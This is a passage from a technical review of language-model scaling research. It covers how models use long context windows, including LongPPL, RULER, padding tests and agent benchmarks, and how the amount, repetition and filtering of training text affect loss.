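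If Shi and colleagues are right, the best window would lengthen with more data, but Uzunoglu and colleagues did not vary the amount. Their 10 billion training tokens were four passes over 2.5 billion. They did vary model size, and the decline persisted up to 750 million parameters, but they list the lack of larger models as a limitation.

Some larger models with long context windows also do worse on short tests. Uzunoglu and colleagues compared long- and short-window versions of Microsoft's Phi-3 and the Allen Institute's OLMo 3, with 3.8 to 32 billion parameters. The long-window version was significantly worse on short tests in 20 of 24 comparisons. But the long-window versions had extra training on different data, so the window isn't the only possible cause.

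### Extending the window of a trained model

Because long windows are expensive to train on, developers usually pretrain on short windows first and then continue on longer documents. If the tasks are short, this second stage may bring no visible benefit. *RLP* (2025) compares windows of 8,000 and 32,000 tokens in the continued training of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, with all other settings equal. The longer window did not improve the model's scores in mathematics and science. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) reports a similar result for fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model to operate a computer's command line. A window of 65,536 tokens gave no significant gain, since most of the good training examples already fitted into 32,768 tokens and longer examples tended to be noisy.

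To detect the benefits of longer context, researchers need to look at the tokens that depend on it. LongPPL calculates perplexity only on tokens selected with a reference model, here Llama 3.1 8B. The model scores each token twice, once with the whole preceding document and once with only about the last 4,000 tokens. LongPPL includes a token if its loss is below 2 nats with the whole document and more than 2 nats higher with the short excerpt. This means that the model must give the right token a probability above 13.5 percent when it has the whole document, and that the distant text must make that probability more than 7.4 times as high.

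In *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early*, Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) applied this measure to 10,000 government reports, each cut to about 32,768 tokens. Only 1.42 percent of the tokens met the conditions, an average of 466 per report, with a range of 6 to 7,127. The reference model predicted another 25.2 percent well with the whole document but better with the excerpt alone.

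The 1.42 percent figure depends on the cutoffs and on the reference model. A token doesn't count if its loss falls from 6 nats to 2.5, or if it falls by only 1.9 nats. A stronger reference model might also benefit from distant text where Llama doesn't. Still, a fall of at least 2 nats on 1.42 percent of tokens lowers the average loss by at least 0.028 nats, before counting changes on the other tokens. That is about half the fall that Hu and colleagues measured for Yi on novels as context grew from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, so a small share of tokens can contribute much of the gain from longer context.

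### A scaling law for training on long documents

Qiao and colleagues trained models of five sizes, first with a window of 4,000 tokens and then with one of 32,000. They varied the amount of text in both stages, for a total of 109 combinations, and fitted the formula

ln(LongPPL) = *A*/*N*ᵃ + *B*/*S*ᵇ + *C*/*T*ᶜ + *K*.

*N* is the number of parameters (not counting those that represent the vocabulary), *S* is the number of tokens in the short-window stage, and *T* is the number in the long-window stage. *K* is the value that would remain if all three grew without limit. Formulas that added the tokens of the two stages predicted less accurately. When the researchers fitted their formula only to the smaller models, it predicted the results of the largest, which had 1.22 billion parameters in total, with an average error of 1.7 percent.

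They then trained this largest model on about 100 billion tokens of the long-window mixture, more than eight times the largest token count used to fit the formula. LongPPL kept falling about as the formula predicted. Scores on RULER also rose, mainly on retrieval tasks of medium difficulty, with no clear sign of leveling off. The gains generally persisted after a further extension of the context window to 128,000 tokens and after fine-tuning for long documents, web search and software tool use.

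The fitted value of *K* is negative, between about −0.6 and −0.8 depending on the data. A loss can't be negative, so the formula must eventually fail. For a model with 10 billion parameters, it would predict a negative loss after about 11 trillion tokens in each stage, or about 30 trillion under a different training schedule. But when the researchers required *K* to be zero or higher, the best fit was zero, and the average error on the largest model rose from 1.7 to 9 percent. Their data therefore show no sign of a floor above zero. This isn't surprising, because LongPPL only includes tokens that a good model can predict from the document, and it doesn't show where the floor for ordinary text lies.

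The study also keeps the window at 32,000 tokens while varying the amount of training. It shows that a model can keep learning to use a window that long for a long time, which is consistent with much of the loss at long context being shortfall. It doesn't test how much a window of 64,000 tokens would add.

### Saturation in a larger model

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training*, followed a much larger model, Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B, which has 80 billion parameters and uses 13 billion for each token. They extended its context window from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens and trained it on another 200 billion tokens, three quarters of them from long documents.

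How soon the model seemed to stop improving depended on the test. In the needle-in-a-haystack test, the model has to find one sentence in a long text. Its score was close to the maximum after 20 billion training tokens and stayed at 100 percent from 50 billion on. Liang and colleagues call this "deceptive saturation", because the perplexity of the correct answer kept falling until about 150 billion tokens, which means the model was still becoming more certain of it. The score on RULER's question-answering tasks, measured after light fine-tuning, rose from 68.7 to a peak of 79.4 at 100 billion tokens. Two other benchmarks improved more slowly after 50 billion.

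The extra training also made the model less sensitive to distraction. Before it, the answer's perplexity rose when the researchers added irrelevant text before the sentence, even though the sentence stayed the same distance from the question. Afterward, the perplexity stayed low in most cases. More data therefore reduces at least some of the shortfall that grows with input length.

On ordinary Chinese and English text and on code, average perplexity fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of training tokens. On this trend, going from 20 to 200 billion tokens would lower perplexity as much as going from 2 to 20 billion. The gain per token shrinks quickly, but a logarithmic curve never levels off. The trend must therefore stop holding at some point, because perplexity can't go below one.

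Liang and colleagues also identified the attention heads, small components of the attention layers, that copy words from the relevant sentence into the answer. Of the 30 heads that did this most before the extra training, 24 were still in the top 30 after 20 billion tokens. Further training mostly strengthened heads that were already copying. This suggests that a model can reuse much of what it learned at shorter distances when it handles longer ones, and so may need less data for distant text than Cagnetta and colleagues' theory implies. But the starting model already had a window of 32,000 tokens, so the experiment covers only one further doubling.

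The evidence for a plateau at 150 billion tokens is weak. It comes from one training run, and the researchers evaluated only one later version of the model, at 200 billion. They also kept the learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights, constant. Qiao and colleagues found that models saved during a constant-rate run have higher and less stable perplexity than models from a run in which the rate declines, and that averaging the last four saved versions removes most of the difference. Some of Hunyuan's apparent saturation could therefore come from the constant learning rate.

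## Tests that give finished models longer inputs

Researchers can also keep a finished model's weights fixed and change only the input. These tests are closer to ordinary use than training experiments are, and most measure accuracy instead of loss. A plateau in accuracy is as ambiguous as a flat loss curve, but some of these tests can help show whether the longer input lacks useful text or the model handles it poorly.

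### The window a model accepts and the part it uses

GPT-2 accepted at most 1,024 tokens. According to *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026), the limit doubled with every generation through GPT-4, jumped to around 100,000 tokens with GPT-4 Turbo, and has passed a million in recent designs that use attention requiring less compute in some layers. *You don't need long context* (2026) reports that many current leading models accept about 256,000 tokens or more.

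How much of such a window is usable depends on the task and on how many errors the user will tolerate, so *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) argues that a usable length is meaningless without a pass mark. Results from Montgomery, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws*, show why. They tested versions of Meta's Llama 2 whose windows had been extended from the original 4,000 tokens with a little extra training. On RULER, the set of artificial tests that Shi and colleagues also used, the 13-billion-parameter version with a 128,000-token window scored as follows:

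| Input length in tokens | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 82% | 68% | 59% | 48% | 45% | 16% |

The usable length is between 4,000 and 8,000 tokens if the pass mark is 80 percent, and between 16,000 and 32,000 if it is 50 percent. Both are a small part of the advertised window.

A window longer than the task needs can still improve scores. At 64,000 tokens, the version with a 64,000-token window scored 28 percent, while the version in the table, which has a longer window, scored 45 percent. The longer window slightly lowered scores on short inputs, as in the training experiments of Uzunoglu and colleagues. The original model scored 86 percent at 4,000 tokens.

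Llama 2 dates from 2023, and the gap was common among models of that period. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that when RULER appeared in 2024, only about half of 17 models performed satisfactorily at 32,000 tokens, although all advertised support for at least that length. It also cites a 2025 test on real software repositories, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 29 percent of problems with 32,000 tokens of input and 3 percent with 256,000.

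### Finding a fact and combining several

In a needle-in-a-haystack test, a model needs only the planted sentence to answer the question. Harder tests scatter the necessary facts across the input. In variable tracking, for example, one line might set X to 5, a line many pages later might set Y equal to X, and the question asks for a variable several steps further on, so the model has to find every assignment that leads to it.

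*Inference for Reasoning Models* tested three Qwen3 models on a six-step version. The 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy had dropped by the time inputs reached 16,000 tokens, while the 14- and 32-billion models were still answering correctly at 28,000, the longest input tested. Each length had only 30 trials, and 30 correct answers out of 30 are compatible with a true error rate of nearly 10 percent, so the larger models may have been becoming less accurate too.

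The best recent evidence on stronger models comes from *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*. Jain and Velingker (2026) tested GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, among others, on lists of about 128,000 tokens of made-up words. One task is to find five consecutive words in alphabetical order. The researchers plant one such run and break up any others that arise by chance. The leading models did quite well on several of the basic tasks.

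Jain and Velingker then made the tasks harder in several ways:

- They added eight decoys, each a run of words in alphabetical order except for one swapped pair.
- They used shorter words, which put more words into the same number of tokens.
- They asked for every run that met a condition instead of any one run, although the list still contained only one.

Performance generally fell sharply. Even the third change, which leaves the input and the right answer the same, greatly lowered most models' accuracy, though Opus improved. A model can stop at the first run if any run will do, but it has to check the whole list to be sure that there is no second one. So the same model can have a usable length of 128,000 tokens for one question and a much shorter one for another about the same text.

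The benchmark may understate what these models can do in practice. Replies had a limit of 16,000 tokens, which left little room to work through such a list word by word. A model that can run code could solve the task with a short program. Newer versions have also replaced all three models.

### Padding a problem with irrelevant text

Retrieval tests get harder with length partly because the model has more to search. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) took short problems that models could already solve and, to remove that difficulty, inserted filler between the facts and the question. They used school mathematics, multiple-choice exam questions, programming problems and a simple task of reading the values of 50 variables and adding three of them.

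At 30,000 tokens with essays as filler, Llama 3.1 8B recited the facts and the question without error for 970 of 1,000 exam problems. Its accuracy on the problems was still 24.2 points lower than without the filler. Recitation was a separate test, so it doesn't prove that the model found the facts every time it tried to solve a problem. But it makes failed retrieval an unlikely explanation for most of the loss.

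Essays can also distract a model, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank spaces. For Llama and another small model, Mistral 7B, they also blocked attention to the filler. The model could then use only the text of the short problem, so the only change was the distance between the facts and the question. The table compares Llama in this condition with GPT-4o, a larger model that could attend to the spaces. Each entry gives accuracy without filler and with 30,000 tokens of it.

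| Task | Llama 3.1 8B, hidden filler | GPT-4o, blank spaces |
|---|---|---|
| Adding three variables | 97.0 → 47.0 | 100 → 100 |
| School mathematics | 86.1 → 66.5 | 87.8 → 80.8 |
| Exam questions | 62.8 → 41.7 | 82.4 → 81.4 |
| Programming | 57.3 → 7.3 | 68.3 → 65.2 |

Llama's losses can't come from a lack of information. Du and colleagues connect them to an explanation from earlier work, that some distances between tokens are much rarer than others in training. But distance doesn't fully explain the losses, because Llama still lost up to 20 points when the spaces came first and the facts stayed right next to the question.

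GPT-4o's losses are much smaller, and Gemini 2.0 scored 6.2 points higher on school mathematics with 30,000 spaces than with none. The large drops therefore seem to be more a weakness of small models than a property of long inputs. Today's best models, which are well over a year newer than GPT-4o, probably won't fail as Llama did.

Du and colleagues also tested a simple remedy. They had the model copy out the relevant facts, then solve the problem from that copy in a new, much shorter input. With 26,250 tokens of essays as filler, this raised Mistral's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 35.5 to 66.7 percent, close to the 70.6 percent it scored without the filler.

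### Adding more worked examples

Worked examples are a different kind of addition, since each one is relevant. A prompt might contain 63 arithmetic problems with their solutions, followed by a new problem. Montgomery and colleagues used up to 511 examples with 12 versions of Llama 2, which had 7 or 13 billion parameters and windows from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. They fitted the results with this formula:

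*P* = [1 − exp(−*A*(*C*/*C*₀)^*p*)] × [1 − exp(−*B*(*n*/*n*₀)^*q*)] × penalty.

*P* is the score on a scale from 0 to 1, *C* is the computing power used in training, and *n* is the length of the prompt in tokens. The other letters are constants, which differ by task. Each bracket rises from zero towards one and levels off. The penalty is close to one while the prompt fits into the window and close to zero when it doesn't. (The paper prints the penalty with its sign reversed.)

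Montgomery and colleagues fitted the formula separately to arithmetic, common-sense questions and translation into English. For common-sense questions, the fitted values were *A* = 99.39, *C*₀ = 1.5 × 10²⁸, *p* = 0.40, *B* = 96.31, *n*₀ = 3,500 and *q* = 1.12. Training the 13-billion-parameter model took about 1.52 × 10²³ operations, so *C*/*C*₀ is about 0.00001. Raising this to the power 0.40 gives about 0.01, and multiplying by *A* gives about 1. The first bracket is therefore about 1 − 1/*e*, or 0.632.

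A common-sense question has about 70 tokens on average. For a question without examples, *n*/*n*₀ is 0.02. Raising this to the power 1.12 and multiplying by *B* gives 1.20, so the second bracket is 1 − exp(−1.20), or 0.70. The predicted score is 0.632 × 0.70, or 44 percent. The table continues the calculation for the version with an 8,000-token window.

| Worked examples | Approximate tokens | Context bracket | Predicted score | Measured score |
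|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 0.70 | 44% | 47% |
| 1 | 140 | 0.93 | 59% | 61% |
| 3 | 280 | 1.00 | 63% | 66% |
| 7 | 560 | 1.00 | 63% | 66% |
| 63 | 4,480 | 1.00 | 63% | 60% |
| 255 | 17,920 | 1.00, but beyond the window | 0% | 0% |

The gain from context is almost complete after three examples. Ten times as much computing power would have a much larger effect, raising the first bracket from 0.632 to 0.92. The plateau at 63 percent as context grows is therefore specific to this model, and a better model would plateau higher.

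The formula fits the Llama 2 data well, with average errors of 1.0 points for arithmetic, 3.7 for common sense and 0.7 for translation. It is less reliable on other models. For common-sense questions, its predictions were 26 points too low for Google's Gemma 2 2B and about 10 points too high for Gemma 2 27B. Multiplying the brackets also builds in the assumption that strong and weak models need equally long prompts to get most of the benefit.

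Adding examples to the prompt improved arithmetic up to 63 examples, but accuracy was lower with 511. The 13-billion-parameter model with a 128,000-token window solved 6.9 percent of the problems without examples, 12.3 percent with three, 15.7 percent with 15, 17.4 percent with 63 and 15.3 percent with 511. The prompts with 511 examples were around 40,000 tokens long, and the same model scored below 50 percent on RULER at 32,000 tokens. Overlooking examples does much less harm than overlooking planted facts, because a model that misses half the examples still has plenty of others that show how to do the task.

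### How false and irrelevant context affects larger models

Real inputs also contain mistakes and irrelevant text. *Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured contextual entrainment, a model's tendency to repeat words that appear in its input. The researchers asked models to complete sentences such as "The capital of Germany is", after first showing them a false statement that the capital is Munich, a true statement about Paris, an unrelated remark or a random word such as "Calculator". They recorded how much the added text raised the model's raw score for the misleading word, before that score was converted into a probability.

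In the Cerebras-GPT family, false statements had less effect on larger models. They raised the score for the false answer, "Munich", by 9.69 in the smallest model, with 111 million parameters, and by 2.30 in the largest, with 13 billion. Since the raw scores are exponents of *e*, these increases multiply the weight of "Munich" by about 16,000 and 10, respectively. The effect of random words instead grew with model size, from an increase of 0.82 to one of 1.97, or from a multiplier of about 2 to about 7.

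Related true statements showed the same trend as false ones, and unrelated remarks showed the same trend as random words, but more weakly in both cases. All four trends also appeared in a second model family, Pythia. Kukreja and colleagues suggest that larger models are better both at copying patterns from the input and at ruling out words that conflict with what they learned in training. A random word doesn't contradict anything the model learned, so in that case only the copying has an effect.

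The stronger effect of random words may rarely matter, since a sevenfold increase in the chance that a model names "Calculator" as Germany's capital still leaves that chance tiny. The tests also used contexts no longer than a sentence and base models of at most 13 billion parameters. Still, the result makes it unsafe to assume that every kind of distraction fades as models grow. Much of the text in a long input full of logs and file listings is more like the random words than the false statements.

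### Missing information or poor handling

*Context Scaling* (Qiu, 2026), a survey and position paper, distinguishes four reasons why a system may not benefit from relevant information, which are useful for sorting these results. The information may be out of reach, a summary may have distorted it, or the software may have left it out of the input or put it in a bad place. The fourth reason, and the only one that is mainly a failure of the model, is that the model may fail to use what it received.

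Most of the declines in this section are weak evidence of how much useful information long inputs contain, because the useful information stayed constant in the padding tests and every list in PredicateLongBench contained the answer. Shi and colleagues' masked-input tests support the same conclusion.

The plateau with more worked examples has a different cause. Three common-sense questions with answers are enough to show the model what kind of reply is wanted, and the next 60 mostly show the same thing, so even an ideal reader would gain little from them. The height of the plateau still depends on the model, as the formula's first bracket implies.

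Du and colleagues' copying method can help separate the causes in less clear-cut cases. If a model does better with its own extract than with the full input, it was handling the full input badly. On one of RULER's question-answering tasks, GPT-4o scored 71.2 percent with 4,000 tokens of input and 63.2 percent with 128,000. Copying out the evidence first raised the lower score to 65.4 percent, recovering about a quarter of the loss. The rest could come from failing to find the evidence or from mistakes in copying it.

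Apart from the planted facts, these tests mostly give the model information it could have learned in training, so they are a poor guide to the value of long inputs in work that depends on new information. But Qiu also notes that a million-token window full of static documentation may add very little.

### What agents gain from longer inputs

An agent is a model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line. Its input includes the files it has opened, error messages and the results of its earlier attempts. Much of this can't be in any training set, because it is private or didn't exist when training ended. Suppose a repair depends on ten settings that appear only in a company's files. A model that has read the files can get all ten right every time, while one that guesses each with even odds does so about once in 1,000 attempts. A plateau on school mathematics is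 not evidence about this kind of gain.

*EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's research group Seed, measures how agents improve during long tasks. Its 134 tasks range from software engineering to formal proofs, and each allows at least 12 hours of work. Agents can submit their work repeatedly and receive feedback. In one task, an agent running GPT-5.5 tried to reproduce the published analysis of a gravitational wave. Its best score rose from 42.8 to 67.0 out of 100 over 224 submissions, only 27 of which raised it noticeably. The record of what had failed gave the agent information it could have obtained only by trying.

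To test whether such experience matters, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 twelve hours on each of 17 tasks, either as one continuous run or as six two-hour attempts from scratch, with the best result kept. Continuous work scored 43.0 and the restarts scored 36.1, so the improvement wasn't just luck from repeated tries. But the restarts also deleted the agent's files, so the 6.9-point difference can't all count as a gain from context.

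In a second experiment, the researchers varied only the context window, comparing Opus 4.8 with windows of 200,000 and one million tokens on 42 tasks. Both versions could keep notes and files, and the software condensed older material when the window filled up. The version with the longer window scored 5.8 points higher after two hours and 4.4 points higher after twelve. This is roughly 2 to 2.5 points for each doubling of the window, at lengths where Hu and colleagues' curves for novels would already be almost flat. It is also a conservative estimate of the benefit of the additional material, because the version with the shorter window could still use summaries and files.

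Returns diminish here too. Across all 134 tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 39.0 after two hours, 45.7 after four and 51.3 after twelve. *EdgeBench* fits an S-shaped curve to the average scores as a function of the logarithm of time. The curve approaches a ceiling, but the paper warns against treating that ceiling as an absolute limit.

The pace of improvement depends heavily on the model. On 18 tasks where different models' first attempts scored about the same, GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, gained roughly eight times as much over two hours as GPT-5-Codex, released in September 2025. A larger share of newer models' submissions were also improvements, which suggests that these models were learning more from each result and not just working faster. Qiu expects that help with selecting and formatting context will lose value as models improve, while access to current information will keep its value for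 tasks that depend on it.

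## Experiments on the amount, repetition and quality of training data

People have written a finite amount of text, so the supply could run out long before loss reaches its floor. Experiments on small models suggest that developers could get several times as much out of the same text as they usually do. But those experiments used a tiny fraction of the text that leading models train on.

### How much text there is

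*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate excludes text whose quality is too low for training and allows for training on the rest more than once.

Many developers don't disclose how much text they use. The Chinese company DeepSeek does, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports more than 32 trillion tokens, about a tenth of the estimated stock.

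Developers may soon use up the remaining nine tenths. The computing power used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Web text grows by only about 3 percent a year, according to figures cited in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025). If developers split the extra computing power equally between larger models and more text, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommend, their training data grows by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, each year. At that rate, a developer who used 32 trillion tokens in 2026 would reach 300 trillion in just under three years. It would take about a year and a half to reach the low end of the estimate and a little over four years to reach the high end.

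Earlier forecasts of this kind predicted too early a date. In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues predicted that developers would use up all high-quality text by 2024. They put that stock at about 10 trillion tokens, less than a third of what DeepSeek now trains on. They later raised their estimate because of two findings. Carefully filtered web pages turned out to be at least as useful as books and scientific papers, which increased the estimate fivefold, and models could train on the same text several times without much harm, which increased it by another factor of two to five.

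The 2024 forecast gives an 80 percent chance that developers will fully use the stock between 2026 and 2032. The date depends on how far they "overtrain", or train a smaller model on more text than is best for the training budget because smaller models are cheaper to run. Villalobos and colleagues expected the stock to be fully used by 2027 with fivefold overtraining and by 2025 with hundredfold. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, take DeepSeek-V4's ratio as 600 training tokens per parameter, about 30 times the optimal ratio implied by Hoffmann and colleagues' results. Yet DeepSeek has used only a tenth of the stock, so the fastest scenario looks wrong, unless laboratories that keep their figures private have used much more.

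The shortage is worse in some languages and subjects. Chinese makes up only 1.3 percent of web content (Stan, 2026, *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*), and the Chinese government plans to build national datasets for AI by 2028.

### What a repeated pass is worth

A developer who runs short of text can train on it again. In 2023, Muennighoff and colleagues found that up to about four passes over the same text were almost as good as fresh text. Meaningful gains continued until about 16 passes and ended at 40, as *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) summarizes the result. Their formula replaces the number of training tokens with an effective number:

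*U* × [1 + *R*\* × (1 − exp(−*R*/*R*\*))].

*U* is the number of different tokens, *R* is the number of passes after the first, and *R*\* is a fitted constant. If *R*\* is 15, for example, four passes are equivalent to 3.7 passes' worth of fresh text, 16 are equivalent to 10.5, and 40 are equivalent to 14.9. With this value of *R*\*, the total can never exceed 16, however many passes are made.

A model that sees the same pages too often starts to memorize them, and its loss on new text rises. This formula doesn't account for that effect, called overfitting, so the loss it predicts never rises with an extra pass. Kim and colleagues point out that the 2023 study left out most of the runs in which overfitting happened.

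Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, use a formula that counts repeated tokens as fresh ones but adds a penalty for overfitting. In the simplest version, the penalty is a constant times *R* × *N*/*U*, where *R* measures repetition, *N* is the number of parameters and *U* is the number of different tokens. The penalty therefore grows with the number of passes and with the size of the model relative to the text. They fitted the formula to hundreds of models with up to a billion parameters. They then used three formulas to work out the best way to use 2 × 10¹⁹ operations on 500 million different tokens, and trained the resulting models.

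| Formula | Parameters | Passes | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard formula (Hoffmann and colleagues) | 700 million | 10 | 20.4 |
| 2023 formula for repeated data | 950 million | 7 | 19.3 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.7 |

With half the computing power, the standard formula recommended a smaller model and 8 passes over the data, and that model reached a perplexity of 19.0. Following the same formula with twice as much computing power would have produced a worse model.

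Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measure the value of repetition more directly by working out how much fresh text would have given each model trained on repeated text the same loss. If two passes over a billion tokens are as good as 1.9 billion fresh tokens, each repeated token is worth 0.9 fresh tokens. In models with 23 to 361 million parameters, a token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. The average value of the repeated tokens fell to one half after about 2.7 × (*D*/*N*)^0.24 passes, where *D* is the total number of training tokens, including repeats, and *N* is the number of parameters. This comes to 5.5 passes at 20 tokens per parameter and 10.6 at 300.

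These results help explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether larger models tolerate less repetition. When all models trained on the same billion tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. When the amount of text grew with the size of the model, the best number hardly changed. The order of the text also matters, since training on one portion many times before moving to the next raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte, even though the model saw every token equally often.

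In Chai and Xiong's fit, training on 500 million different tokens gives the lowest loss with 164 million parameters and 5.3 passes over the data. Beyond that point, more computing power makes the model worse however the developer uses it. This may not be a hard limit on what a fixed amount of text can teach, because Chai and Xiong used a single training recipe throughout, and the recipe matters a great deal.

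### Training with unlimited computing power

Kim and colleagues asked how low the loss could go if text were scarce and computing power were unlimited. They used only 200 million tokens of web text, which let them apply far more computing power per token than anyone would in practice.

With the usual recipe, too many passes over the data or too many parameters caused overfitting. Even with the best number of passes for each size, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The lowest loss was 3.75.

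The most important change was to weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each training step. A pattern survives only if the text keeps reinforcing it, so strong weight decay makes it harder to memorize individual passages. The usual setting is 0.1, but the best setting for the larger models was 3.2. With this change, larger models were always better, and the loss followed

*L* = 3.43 + 0.05/*N*^1.02,

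with *N* in billions of parameters. By this fit, even an infinitely large model would only reach 3.43.

Kim and colleagues got below that limit with ensembles, which combine the predictions of several separately trained models. Members of an ensemble seem to learn different things from the same text. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each already had a loss below 3.43. For an ensemble with unlimited members of unlimited size, the estimated loss was 3.17, and the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match it. The 5.17 figure relies on several extrapolations, but an actual ensemble of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each performed as well as the standard recipe would with 3.75 times as much text.

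The advantage was about the same at 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens. The fitted curves for all three recipes (standard, strong weight decay and ensembles) approached similar floors, between 1.89 and 1.96 nats. If the floor is about 1.93, the best recipe cuts the loss above it at 200 million tokens from 1.82 to 1.24, about a third. Better methods therefore seem to change how much text a model needs to reach a given loss, but not the floor. Each curve was fitted to only four amounts of text, though, so these floors are uncertain, like those fitted in other scaling laws.

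In a more practical test, the researchers continued training Meta's Llama 3.2 3B on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models trained repeatedly on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6 percent on three mathematics tests. A single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens with an earlier paper's settings scored 39.2 percent. Some of the ensemble's advantage comes from better settings, because a smaller batch size and repeated passes alone raised the score of a single model trained on the 4 billion tokens from 30.6 to 35.8 percent.

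Other studies have found similar results. Lovelace and colleagues found that a weight decay of 1.0 reduces their overfitting penalty by about 70 percent. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) adds random masking of the input to strong weight decay, and estimates that this helps as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text. Research reviewed in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that diffusion language models also get substantially more from each unique token when the data is repeated many times.

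### How selection can beat a power law

Developers can also choose which text to train on. Scaling laws usually describe training on text sampled at random from one source, but in theory a model can learn much faster from well-chosen examples.

Suppose a learner has to find a cutoff somewhere between 0 and 1. Each example is a number labeled as above or below the cutoff. Only the closest example on each side matters, so *n* random examples locate the cutoff to within about 1/*n*, and a precision of one millionth takes about a million examples. A learner who always picks the midpoint of the remaining gap needs only 20, because each example halves the gap. The error falls as a power law with random examples and exponentially with examples chosen this way.

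In 2022 Ben Sorscher and colleagues developed this idea for a simple neural classifier in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, and also observed scaling better than a power law in image recognition. In their theory, it is best to keep the hardest examples when data is plentiful and the easiest when it is scarce.

But the learner in the cutoff example still needs about a million numbers to choose from, or none will be close enough to the cutoff. Selection reduces the number of examples the model trains on, and therefore the computing power it needs, but someone still has to collect just as many examples. If language works the same way, selection should help most when computing power is scarce and least when text is scarce.

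### Better corpora against better models

Patel and Han used small models to test how much progress came from data. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published recipe for building and training a model and one public collection of text. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to the Allen Institute's OLMo 2. The collections ranged from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had recommended, to UltraFineWeb, a heavily filtered selection from a much larger crawl of the web. They trained combinations of recipes and collections with between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ operations. Since loss on different collections isn't comparable, they measured average scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions.

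At 10¹⁹ operations, switching from the 2019 data collection to the 2025 one was equivalent to using 12.0 times as much computing power, a gain of 51 percent a year. Switching from the 2019 model recipe to the 2025 one was equivalent to using 3.7 times as much computing power, or 24 percent a year.

They also trained all 49 combinations of recipe and collection at about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations. The sum of one number for the recipe and one for the collection explained 88 percent of the variation in scores, so a better collection helped about as much with an old recipe as with a new one. The gains in computing power don't multiply, though. Patel and Han put the combined improvement at 57 percent a year, or a factor of 15 over six years, which is less than the factor of 44 from multiplying the separate gains of 12.0 and 3.7.

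The choice of benchmarks probably favors some collections. The Pile, which includes scientific papers, patents and computer code, did much worse than the older and smaller OpenWebText. Patel and Han suggest that much of this material helps little with multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. The learning rate also affects the results, and the grid used only one training run for each combination.

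Patel and Han give several reasons why the result may not hold for large models:

- The main contribution of research on models was to make very large training runs possible at all. Better recipes prevent unstable training and use memory more efficiently, which matters little in a small run.
- Some improvements help only with long contexts, and these experiments used 2,048 tokens.
- A small model has little capacity, so poor text wastes more of it. A large model may be able to learn from almost anything.
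- A laboratory that filters aggressively might have to repeat the remaining text dozens of times. Overtraining makes this problem worse.

Most of the newer collections also come from the same crawl of the web, so better selection can't go on forever.

### Filtered text against the whole web

Mohri and colleagues tested whether large models still need filtered training data. They used text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that contained 240 trillion tokens before 2023. DCLM-Baseline, a widely used filtered version, keeps about 1 percent of the archive, or 3.8 trillion tokens.

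One experiment applied five filters of different strictness to a random sample of 670 million tokens, keeping between 2 and 50 percent of it. It then trained models of several sizes on each version, with many passes, and compared their lowest losses on three other collections of web, educational and synthetic text. The unfiltered sample gave the worst results with little computing power, but with enough it beat all five filtered versions in models with at least 330 million parameters. A model with 15 million parameters still did better with most of the filters after 100 billion training tokens.

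Large models could learn even from deliberately bad text. When Mohri and colleagues added web pages with their words in random order, the 330-million-parameter model eventually did better than without them, except with the largest addition, which was eight times the original sample. In that case, the loss was still falling when training stopped. A scrambled page that mentions France and Paris still shows that the two words go together. Pages of random letters did little harm to large models.

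With larger samples, models need more training before unfiltered text gives better results than filtered text. For a model with a billion parameters, training on unfiltered text overtook training on text from one moderately strict filter after about one pass over 670 million tokens, three passes over 2 billion and ten over 10 billion. Mohri and colleagues extrapolate that training on the full 240 trillion tokens would overtake training on the filtered text at about 10³⁰ operations. They estimate that the largest pretraining runs use about 5 × 10²⁶, some 2,000 times less, and expect filtering to remain important while computing power is limited.

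Mohri and colleagues' training settings may have put the filtered text at a disadvantage. The strictest filter left only 14 million tokens. A larger version with 100 million also did worse than the unfiltered text, but both sets are small enough to cause severe overfitting. Mohri and colleagues tried weight decay only up to 0.5, while Kim and colleagues found that the best values for 200 million tokens were between 0.8 and 3.2. Stronger weight decay might help the small filtered sets most and delay the point at which the unfiltered text gives better results.

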